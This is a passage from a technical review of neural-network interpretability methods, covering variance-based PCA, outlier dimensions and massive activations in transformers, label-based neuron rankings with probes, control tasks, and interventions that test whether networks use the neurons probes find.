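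Part of the reason is that networks learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to get more variance. A linear classifier could read the easy answer with at least 98% accuracy even from an untrained network. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard answer to completion before introducing the easy one, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy answer still had more.

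The other cause is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways, each leaving different intermediate results in the hidden state. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The variance then spreads over those intermediate results instead of the final answer. To test this, the researchers measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four parity inputs, which covers any intermediate result computed from them. Including this variance didn't close the gap in networks that had learned both answers together. In networks that had learned the hard answer first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard answer had a little more variance. Both causes are therefore needed to explain the result.

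It is unclear why the easy answer's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered that answer, and why it grew most while accuracy on the hard answer was improving fastest. Lampinen and colleagues suggest some "cooperative pressure" between the two, but don't identify a mechanism.

These are small networks trained on artificial data, chosen so that the correct computation is known. The researchers found similar biases in image networks and transformers, where features that the model outputs earlier in a sequence also get more variance. Some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reverse the bias. Even so, variance depends on the history of training as well as on what the network computes. A classifier can compensate for a weak signal with larger weights, so the last layer doesn't force the two shares to be equal.

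### Outlier dimensions in transformers

In transformers, a few coordinates can dominate the geometry of the residual stream. Most researchers call these outlier dimensions, but Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call them rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite*. The two studied four early language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet), each with 768 coordinates per layer.

They started with cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two hidden states are. It is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ over all coordinates, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so each coordinate makes a separate contribution. For random pairs of words in layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate contributed 99.6% of the average similarity. Part of this comes from a large constant offset. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation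 of 0.77. PCA would subtract that constant, but outlier dimensions also have disproportionately high variance, which PCA keeps. When they removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variation in the old ones.

Timkey and van Schijndel then set each coordinate to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. The outlier coordinates correlated strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. Standardising every coordinate brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning, so coordinates with much less variance already held useful information.

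### Massive activations

Larger language models have a more extreme version, in which a handful of values are thousands of times larger than normal. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a value above 100 that is at least around 1,000 times the median. Massive activations appear at only a few positions, such as the first token (a word or piece of a word) or the first full stop, whereas an outlier dimension is large at many positions. Llama 2 7B has at most four massive activations per layer, in coordinates 1415 and 2533. None of the outlier dimensions the researchers identified in the 7B and 13B versions shared a coordinate with a massive activation.

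The largest activation in the 7B model averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. That standard deviation is small relative to the mean, but it gives a variance of about 20,000. More typical activations in the same layer had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6, so their variances were below 0.4. A ranking by variance would put this massive activation far ahead of them.

Sun and colleagues tested separately whether the model depends on the level of the massive activations and on their variation. In the layer where these activations first appear, they replaced them with either zero or their means. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The accuracy is an average over five question sets.

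| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Llama 2 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting these values to zero makes the model collapse, but holding them constant doesn't hurt its performance on these tests. They act as constants, like the bias b in a layer. This is strong evidence against using variance as a measure of importance, and it also shows how misleading it can be to ablate a neuron by setting it to zero.

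Massive activations can also dominate a PCA of an ordinary text's hidden states. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and one coordinate is 2,557 at the first token and near zero elsewhere. That coordinate's variance over the tokens is about 65,000. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.6, their variances total only about 1,500. The first component would then hold about 98% of the variance and do little more than distinguish the first token from the rest.

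Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a general version of this for hidden states whose mean has not been subtracted. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The largest sum of squared projections onto any direction, σ₁², then satisfies

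σ₁² ≥ M + αR

This holds because the direction of the first token captures M + αR, and the best direction captures at least as much. If M is 100 times R, a single direction captures at least 99% of the total, whatever the text is about. When the researchers deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the massive activation didn't form, and activity in later layers stayed spread over more directions. An analyst can avoid much of the problem more simply by leaving out the affected tokens before running PCA.

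Several 2026 papers explain where the large values come from. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace them to one or two early feed-forward blocks that act as quadratic amplifiers. For an affected coordinate k, the block's output is approximately

λ_k (s · h)²

where h is the block's normalised input, s is a direction that all affected coordinates nearly share, and λ_k is very large. Only a few tokens line up with s, and for those tokens all affected coordinates spike together. The residual stream then carries the values forward until a late block adds roughly the opposite amount. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also find that the values originate in one layer, but give a role to the learned weights of the normalisation step before the feed-forward block, which amplify the first token more than the others.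 Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether the spike occurs.

It is less clear whether models benefit from massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) finds that the growth of massive activations during training closely tracks how well a model withstands small adversarial changes to its input. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that changes to the architecture can suppress them without making the model worse at predicting text. This is consistent with the collapse in Llama 2, because a network already trained with massive activations relies on them, while one trained without them can store its constants elsewhere.

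### Where the leading components do carry the task

The best evidence for PCA comes from networks trained for a narrow task. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy. The inputs were the number of protons, the number of neutrons and the property to predict, and the data covered 3,363 nuclei. To test the principal components of a layer's activations, they kept the first k, set the rest to zero, converted the result back into activations and ran the remaining layers. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the performance.

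This test alone doesn't show that the very first components matter. In the toy network, the first two components reproduce the output exactly, yet the first contributes nothing useful. Kitouni and colleagues found more direct evidence by moving the vector that represents the proton number along its first component. The predicted binding energy changed steadily, much as it does in the standard physical formula, where the largest term grows with the size of the nucleus. In three dimensions, the vectors for successive proton numbers form a helix. The researchers fitted a helix to them and altered its shape, and stretching it shifted the predictions by a constant. This check was important because PCA can produce smooth waves from data that contain none, an artefact called phantom oscillations.

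The nuclear networks have almost nothing irrelevant to represent, because their inputs are two numbers and the name of a property, and the output depends on all three. A language model reads text that varies in topic, style, length and position, and most of that variation is irrelevant to any one task. PCA should therefore work better when the task accounts for more of the differences between inputs.

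Fine-tuning can make the directions of greatest variance hold the task's signal. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman and colleagues (2023) studied models fine-tuned on a single classification task. They found that outlier dimensions from the original training persisted, and that a single one could be enough to complete the task with little error. Timkey and van Schijndel, whose results seem to conflict with this, studied models trained for general word prediction and measured effects on word prediction. A plausible explanation is that training on one label makes that label a major source of variation, which the model can easily encode in coordinates that are already large. Deleting outlier dimensions as noise is therefore risky in a fine-tuned model.

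PCA does worse against methods that use labels. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. Its PCA directions detected concepts much less accurately than directions found by subtracting the average hidden state on text without the concept from the average on text with it. Texts about the same concept differ in many other ways, and the component with the most variance can easily capture one of those differences instead of the concept.

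### Aligned and oblique networks

Whether the output comes from high-variance directions depends partly on the size of the output weights. Suppose that the output is o = w·x, and measure typical sizes by the square root of the average square. Then

size of o = ρ · ‖w‖ · size of x

ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the weights w line up with the directions in which activity varies most. Its square is the average of cos²(w, u_k) over the principal components u_k, weighted by each component's share of the variance.

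The task fixes the size of the output, so if the output weights w have a small norm ‖w‖, the activity has to be large or well aligned with them. If ‖w‖ is large, strong activity along w would overshoot the target, so the strong activity has to lie almost at right angles to w, and the output comes from a small component along w that the weights amplify. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and Oblique Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks*, call these two solutions aligned and oblique. They found that training leads to aligned networks when the initial output weights are small and oblique networks when they are large.

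The toy network is oblique. Its output has size 1, its weights have length 2.83 and its hidden states have typical size 5.28, so ρ = 1/(2.83 × 5.28) ≈ 0.07. One component describes 97% of its activity, but describing its output also requires the second. In a trained network, we can likewise compare the number of components needed to reconstruct the activity with the number needed to reconstruct the output. If the output needs many more, the leading components are a poor guide to it.

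Unlike h1 in the toy network, strong activity in an oblique recurrent network may be useful, because the recurrent weights can convert it at the next time step into the small part of the activity that produces the output. Deleting a high-variance direction might therefore leave the current output unchanged but disrupt later ones.

### Separating signal variance from the rest

Two extensions of PCA, both developed for brain recordings, split the variance by where it comes from. Cross-validated PCA uses repetition. Stringer and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to study the visual cortex of mice, where a neuron's response to the same image changes from one showing to the next. Present each of S stimuli twice, and call the centred responses x_s and x′_s. Compute the principal components u_k from the first set only. The reliable variance of component k is then estimated by

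v_k = (1/S) Σ_s (u_k · x_s)(u_k · x′_s)

Ordinary PCA would use (u_k · x_s)², which adds the noise variance to the signal variance. In the product of two presentations of the same stimulus, the noise tends to average out because it is independent between them, while the response to the stimulus remains because it is present in both. The method needs no labels, but the experimenter must know which responses belong to the same stimulus.

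For artificial networks, it is hard to decide what counts as a repetition. Most networks give the same hidden state for the same input, so a literal repetition has no noise to remove and v_k equals the ordinary variance. One could instead pair different inputs that share a value of the task variable, such as two unrelated sentences with plural subjects. If inputs to the toy network are paired so that they share y but have independently drawn values of n, the variance of the first component falls from 27.01 to 0.01, while the second stays at 0.88, so the ranking is reversed. If the pairs also share n, the first component keeps all of its variance, because the method keeps whatever repeats, whether or not it matters for the task.

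Stringer's work has also led to comparisons with artificial networks. In *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks*, Morales, di Santo and Muñoz (2023) trained echo state networks (recurrent networks with fixed internal connections) to classify images. Only networks close to the edge of instability had the same encoding properties as the mouse cortex, and these networks also classified best.

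Demixed PCA uses labels. It first splits the activity into parts by averaging. To get the part X_s that depends on the stimulus, average over everything else, and do the same for each other variable, such as time. It then finds a separate decoder and encoder for each part. For stimulus and time, Kobak and colleagues minimise

L = ‖X_s − F_s D_s X‖² + ‖X_t − F_t D_t X‖²

Each decoder D receives the full, mixed activity X but has to reconstruct only one part of it, so fitting favors decoders that cancel everything else. This is possible because the decoder no longer has to be the transpose of the encoder. The encoder describes where in the activity a variable appears, and the decoder describes how to read that variable without interference.

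Kobak and colleagues compared standard PCA with demixed PCA on 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations three seconds apart and reported which had the higher frequency. About 90% of the signal variance depended only on time within the trial, not on the vibrations or the decision. Standard PCA produced components that mixed time, stimulus and decision, while demixed PCA separated them almost completely and explained nearly as much variance. Information about the first vibration appeared in three different components, one while the monkey felt it, one during the delay and one during the second vibration. A direction that holds the signal at one moment may therefore not hold it a second later.

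Demixed PCA needs a label for every variable it separates and data that cover the combinations of their values. Otherwise, the averages mix one variable with another. If the recordings are noisy, it also needs enough trials per combination to average out the noise. Even then, a linear decoder may not separate the variables.

In the toy network, the encoder for the label is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.8), which correctly gives the label's strength in each unit. The decoder is ambiguous because many sets of weights recover y with no error, including the network's own, (0, 2, −2, 0), and (0, 0, 0, 1.25). An algorithm that favors small weights, as most do, returns roughly (−0.11, 0.55, −0.02, 0.91). These weights recover the label perfectly, but mostly from h4, which has no connection to the output.

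## Which neurons let an observer read the answer, and does the network use them?

If every input has a label, researchers can score a neuron by how well it predicts the label instead of by how much it varies. In most of this work, the inputs are words in sentences and the label is a grammatical property, such as tense, gender or part of speech. A neuron that varies only with sentence length gets a low score, however active it is. A high score shows that a neuron encodes information about the label, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

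### Four ways to rank neurons with labels

One approach is to train a linear probe and rank neurons by its weights. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, did this with the hidden states of recurrent networks that translate text or predict the next word. Let h be the hidden state for a word. The probe has a vector of weights θ_l for each label l, with one weight per neuron, and it predicts

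P(l | h) = exp(θ_l · h) / Σ_l′ exp(θ_l′ · h)

Training minimises

−Σ log P(y | h) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

where y is the correct label and the sum runs over the words. The λ₁ term adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. The λ₂ term adds up their squares, which spreads the weight over a group of correlated neurons instead of leaving it all on one of them. For a single label, the ranking is simply the order of the absolute weights. To rank neurons for all labels together, Dalvi and colleagues took the few neurons that hold a small percentage of each label's total weight, put them at the top, and then raised the percentage in steps, adding new neurons as they appeared.

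The probe correctly identified the part of speech of 93.5% of words from the neurons of an English-to-French translation network. When the researchers set all but the top tenth of neurons to zero, it was still right for 69.8% of words, compared with 15.8% when they kept only the bottom tenth. But when they trained a new probe on each set, the gap shrank to 89.1% for the top tenth against 80.6% for the bottom. The bottom neurons therefore held much of the information too, but the first probe had given them too little weight to use it.

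Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspect that weights are a fragile basis for ranking neurons, because weights depend on each neuron's variance, correlations between neurons and the penalties. They instead choose neurons by performance, using a greedy search that starts with the best single neuron and repeatedly adds the one that improves predictions most. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons this way would take close to 40,000 training runs.

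They avoid this by assuming that the hidden states for each label follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y. Bayes' rule then gives a classifier:

P(y | h) = P(y) N(h; μ_y, Σ_y) / Σ_y′ P(y′) N(h; μ_y′, Σ_y′)

If a vector is normally distributed, so is any subset of its coordinates, and deleting the other neurons' entries from the full mean and covariance gives those of the subset. Fitting the distributions once, on all 768 neurons, therefore gives a probe for every subset S. At each step, the search adds the neuron that most increases Σ log P(y | h_S) on words the probe hasn't seen.

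Across 36 languages, about 35 neurons in the final layer of multilingual BERT gave, on average, a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical property, and more neurons added little. The method's weakness is that it assumes neuron activations follow a normal distribution, and many don't. The estimated information sometimes fell as neurons were added, although the true amount can't decrease.

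Antverg and Belinkov proposed a simpler ranking that they call Probeless, because it involves no classifier. Let q_j(z) be neuron j's average activation over all words with label z. The neuron's score is

r_j = Σ |q_j(z) − q_j(z′)|

summed over all pairs of labels. With two labels, this ranks neurons by the absolute difference between the two class means. Computing it takes only averaging and sorting.

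Sparse probing, the method of *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limits a linear probe to at most k neurons and searches for the k that best predict the label. For small k, a filter first keeps the neurons whose mean activations differ most between classes, and an exact solver can then choose among them. For larger k, the method trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, trains a new probe on them alone, and repeats with fewer each time. Retraining matters because a neuron's weight can change a lot once neurons correlated with it are removed. Repeating the search for different values of k shows how many neurons the probe needs to read the label.

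### The toy network under label-based scores

The table gives three of these scores for the toy network. The probe weights come from the smallest-norm probe that recovers the label exactly, described at the end of the previous section. The Gaussian score is the average log-probability that a Gaussian probe on each unit alone gives to the correct label, which is −0.69 for guessing and 0 for certainty. A normal distribution must have some spread, so the score for h4 is the limit as the noise we add to the unit goes to zero.

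| Unit | Mean difference | Probe weight | Gaussian score | Does the output depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = 5n | 0 | −0.11 | −0.69 | No |
| h2 = 0.5y + n | 1 | 0.55 | −0.59 | Yes |
| h3 = n | 0 | −0.02 | −0.69 | Yes |
| h4 = 0.8y | 1.6 | 0.91 | 0 | No |

h4 ranks first on all three scores, and a sparse probe with k = 1 also selects it, because a single cut-off on h4 separates the labels perfectly. Using labels to rank the neurons moves h1 out of first place, but the network doesn't use h4 either. Unit h3, which the output depends on, ranks last or ties for last, and a filter by mean difference would discard it before a sparse search began. A large probe weight doesn't always indicate signal, because a probe can use one neuron to cancel a distractor in another, as the next section explains.

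Like variance, the mean difference and the probe weight depend on a neuron's scale. If h4 were 0.08y, it would still determine the label, but its mean difference would be only 0.16. The smallest-norm probe would then have weights of 1.95 on h2 and 0.32 on h4, so both scores would rank h2 first. The Gaussian score would stay the same, because rescaling a neuron doesn't change how well the probe predicts from it.

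### What sparse probes found in language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* applied sparse probing to the MLP activations of seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes were trained to predict over 100 features of the text, such as its language, a word's part of speech, or facts about a person mentioned in it.

In early layers, single neurons could look more specialised than they were. For two-word phrases such as "social security", probing found many neurons that almost perfectly separated the phrase from phrases containing only one of the two words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. But the sum of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because few other phrases activated all three. Superposition means storing more features than there are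 neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons.

Middle layers had neurons that seemed to respond to one kind of context, such as French text. One neuron responded to the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting single context neurons to zero made predictions worse mainly in the matching context, so in these cases the model used neurons that an observer could read. How much it used them depended on model size. Ablating one neuron increased the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000, a difference that a probe's accuracy alone would not have predicted.

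On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but the trend varied by feature. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some changed little, and others split into finer features. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

A ranking of neurons also depends on the negative examples, the ones without the label. A probe trained to tell politicians' names from random words may pick a neuron that responds to any person, while one trained to tell them from other people's names may pick a neuron that responds to anything political. One neuron detected titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 penalises both false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). Yet less than half of the text that activated it was paper titles.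 The rest was section titles, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score. Sparse probes can also miss neurons that matter, because a probe needs only one of two neurons that hold the same information.

### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

Researchers had usually tested a ranking with the same probe that produced it. If the probe did well on the top k neurons, they counted that as evidence that the ranking was good. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that the result depends on both the neurons and the probe, and designed an experiment to separate the two effects.

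They used hidden states from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. They covered nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, not all of which occur in every language, for a total of 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they ranked the neurons by linear probe weights, by greedy Gaussian selection and by Probeless. They also reversed each ranking, so that the worst neurons came first, and added a random order. They then trained a linear and a Gaussian classifier on the top k neurons of each of the seven rankings, for k up to 150.

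In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of classifier could outweigh the choice of neurons. In some combinations, once the sets were large enough, the Gaussian classifier did better with random neurons, or even with neurons from a reversed ranking, than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons. In others, the Gaussian classifier modelled the activations so poorly that the linear classifier beat it even when using random neurons or neurons from a reversed ranking. Testing each method only with its own classifier would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the rankings.

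The rankings were informative, since the same classifier usually did best with a ranking in its proper order, worse with random neurons and worst with the reversed order. For small sets, the Gaussian ranking was the best, and even the linear classifier did better with it than with neurons ranked by its own weights. For larger sets, the linear ranking was better. Antverg and Belinkov suggest this is because the Gaussian method's greedy search checks every neuron individually but only a tiny share of the larger sets, and because it misses informative neurons that don't follow a normal distribution. Probeless usually came third.

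*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) similarly found that the Gaussian classifier is hard to beat on a few neurons but weak on many. It compared its own probe with the linear and Gaussian classifiers on random sets of BERT's neurons. With 10 neurons, the new probe extracted more information than the linear classifier in 99% of the experiments, but more than the Gaussian one in only half. With 250 neurons, it beat the Gaussian classifier in 99%.

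### Control tasks and memorised words

A probe can do well on uninformative neurons by recognising words, because BERT's hidden state depends strongly on which word it stands for. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that recognises "walk" and learns that it is a verb, without any information about the word's role in the sentence. This strategy often works. In the English data of Dalvi and colleagues, guessing each word's most frequent part of speech was right 91.6% of the time, only 1.9 percentage points less than their probe.

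Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They draw a random label for each distinct word in the vocabulary, give that label to every occurrence of the word, and train the same kind of probe on the new labels. Knowledge of grammar is useless for this control task, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which label belongs to which word. The probe's selectivity is

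selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early model that produces a vector for each word in its context:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

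The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about grammar in the hidden state. Selectivity can also change which layer appears to hold the information. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4.

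Antverg and Belinkov used the same measure and found that, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear one in every combination. Part of its accuracy came from memorising words. This fits the results for parts of speech, where the Gaussian classifier tended to be more accurate even with badly ranked neurons. Many of those labels, such as pronoun or determiner, cover only a few common words that are easy to memorise. The Gaussian classifier is probably less selective because it fits many more quantities. With 150 neurons, it estimates 150 means and 11,325 variances and covariances for each label, while a linear classifier has 150 weights and a constant.

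Control tasks rest on the assumption that hidden states can't hold the information needed for random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this with a probe that works by prompting the model itself. The probe correctly predicted 74.48% of random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection is reasonable, because each random label is a function of the word, and the hidden state usually identifies the word. A high control score can therefore mean that the representation makes words easy to recognise or that the probe is good at memorising. Selectivity is still useful for comparing two classifiers on the same neurons.

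The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will help the model recover an answer when copied into another run. Hidden states from earlier in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

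### Changing the neurons instead of reading them

Even a selective probe measures only what information neurons encode, not whether the network uses it. Dalvi and colleagues had already found that setting a translation network's neurons to zero in the order their probe ranked them hurt translation less than following a ranking that used no labels. The label-free ranking scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in separately trained networks. This result is unsurprising, since translation requires much more than information about parts of speech. A fair test has to measure whether the network uses a neuron *for the attribute in question*.

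Antverg and Belinkov built such a test. They changed the top k neurons of the hidden state for a word, let the remaining layers of BERT run, and checked which word the model now predicted at that position. They compared two kinds of change. One was ablation to zero. The other they call translation, in the geometric sense of a shift. It moves each neuron from the average for the word's own label z towards the average for another label z′:

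h_j ← h_j + α_j (q_j(z′) − q_j(z))

The factor α_j is largest for the top-ranked neuron and falls to zero for the lowest-ranked one. Its largest value in the main results was 8.

To check that only the attribute changed, the researchers counted how often the predicted word kept its lemma, or dictionary form, but changed its value for the attribute. They call this "correct lemma, wrong value". If the attribute is tense, a change from "makes" to "made" counts, but a change to "make" or "prepared" does not. They ran the test in English, Spanish and French.

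Ablation had little effect. In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, caused no more errors. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or meaningless punctuation. Translation, which shifts the neurons' values, worked much better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 neurons from the Probeless ranking changed the predicted word in 49% of cases, and in 37% of all cases the new word had the correct lemma and another gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors in 1% of cases and produced no words with the correct lemma and another gender.

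The toy network illustrates a possible reason the two interventions differ. To translate h2 from y = +1 to y = −1, we subtract its mean difference of 1. The output changes from +1 to 2(h2 − 1 − h3) = −1, whatever the value of n. If we set h2 to zero instead, the output becomes −2n, which doesn't depend on the label. Zeroing h2 removes the evidence for one label without supplying evidence for the other. In BERT, the remaining neurons probably also hold enough information about gender to make up for the missing ones.

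The translation test can find neurons whose signal the network uses, but it misses neurons the network uses only to cancel a distractor. Unit h3 is an example. The output depends on it, but its mean is the same for both labels, so translation doesn't change its activation.

The table shows the share of words that changed as intended, with the number of translated neurons in brackets. Each figure is from the point where translating more neurons added almost no further intended changes.

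| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

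Probeless had the highest share in 19 of the 24 combinations in this test, the linear ranking in five and the Gaussian ranking in none. This nearly reverses the probing results, where Probeless usually came third and the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets. Probeless had a smaller lead on XLM-R, another multilingual model, where it won 11 combinations, the linear ranking won eight and the two tied in five.

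Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to choose neurons that the model uses. The evidence is weaker than the counts suggest, because the test favours Probeless. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference, so for any k it selects the neurons that translation will move furthest. Probeless also caused more errors of other kinds, as expected from a larger disturbance. The linear ranking may share some of this advantage, since its top neurons overlapped most with those of Probeless.

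A factor of 8 also moves the top neuron eight times the distance between two class means. This may be far outside its normal range, so the model's response may differ from how it uses the neuron on ordinary text. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) intervenes more cautiously. It sets each neuron to the 1st or 99th percentile of its activations over the whole dataset, then measures the effect on both a probe and the model's output.

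### Why encoded and used information overlap

Neither objection undermines the more general finding that the neurons from which a classifier predicts best need not be the ones that change the output most. The two groups still overlap, because a network's output depends on its input only through its hidden states. If the output is reliably right about tense, the hidden states from which the network computes it must together hold information about tense. An observer who searches for that information will often find some of the neurons that the network uses. In Antverg and Belinkov's data, the top 100 neurons of all three rankings shared more neurons than expected by chance in every combination.

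The overlap is incomplete because information can stay in a hidden state after the network has stopped using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* suggests that attention in its object-counting vision transformers may first copy information about the count from the objects' positions to a separate summary position, which the model uses to produce its answer, and later stop copying it.

A probe may also read information that is irrelevant to the task. In "the keys to the cabinet", the grammatical number of "keys" determines whether "is" or "are" should follow. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls the number of "cabinet" a nuisance property, but a probe may well be able to read both.

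A probe with a penalty on its weights finds the easiest way to read one label. But training fits the network's weights to all of its tasks at once, so the network may read that label from different neurons than the probe does.

### Tests on newer models

More recent experiments have mostly tested directions or learned features instead of single neurons selected by a probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studied a probe that detects true statements in the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split those hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. The features most aligned with the probe's weights and the features that most affected the model's output overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped up to 27%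 of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones. A feature that a probe uses is therefore more likely than a random one to affect the output, but a probe's weights are still a poor way to choose the most influential features.

Other experiments also suggest that mean differences find used information better than probe weights do. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the two for steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden state to change a model's behaviour. For truthfulness, with side effects held equal, the best probe direction changed the model's preference between answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. A stronger push alone therefore doesn't explain the mean difference's advantage, though it might in the translation test. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*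 (2025) likewise finds that a logistic-regression probe can separate the values a model expresses without giving the most effective direction for changing them. Both results concern whole directions, so they support the idea behind Probeless but not its ranking of individual neurons.

A mean difference doesn't prove that the network uses a neuron either, as h4 in the toy network shows. *COMPASS* (2026) makes the same point about attention heads. A difference between right and wrong answers can be computed for every head, including those with no influence on the output, so choosing heads by that difference alone can select some that do nothing or push the model the wrong way.

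Probe accuracy also can't rank layers when it is equally high at all of them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports 100% probe accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, while interventions had their effect mainly around layer 5. In another model, BAGEL, probes were accurate at only some layers, but intervening along a single direction had no effect.

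## How is signal told apart from activity that the network cancels out?

The weights of a linear classifier both pick up the signal and cancel the distractors mixed into it. A neuron can get a large weight for either reason, and you can't tell which from the weight's size. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and treated the weights as a map of where the brain processes a stimulus. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why such maps mislead and how to correct them, and the same correction works for hidden states.

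### Filters and patterns

The correction depends on distinguishing two vectors, each with one entry per neuron. The filter w contains the weights that extract a variable from the activity, as in the readout o = w·h. The pattern a gives the average change in each neuron's activation when that variable rises by one.

To derive the pattern, subtract the means from h and o, then split the hidden state into a part proportional to the output and a remainder:

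h = a·o + ε

Choose a so that the remainder ε is uncorrelated with o. Multiplying both sides by o and averaging over the inputs removes ε and leaves Cov(h, o) = a·Var(o). Therefore

a = Cov(h, o) / Var(o) = C w / Var(o)

where C is the covariance matrix of h. If the neurons are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, C only rescales w, so the filter and the pattern point the same way. If several neurons share a distractor, the two usually differ.

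In one example from Haufe and colleagues, two channels record brain activity under two conditions. Only the first channel's average depends on the condition, but the two channels' noise is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This cancels noise and raises the correlation between the classifier's score and the condition to 0.92, from 0.83 for the first channel alone. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly picks out only the first channel.

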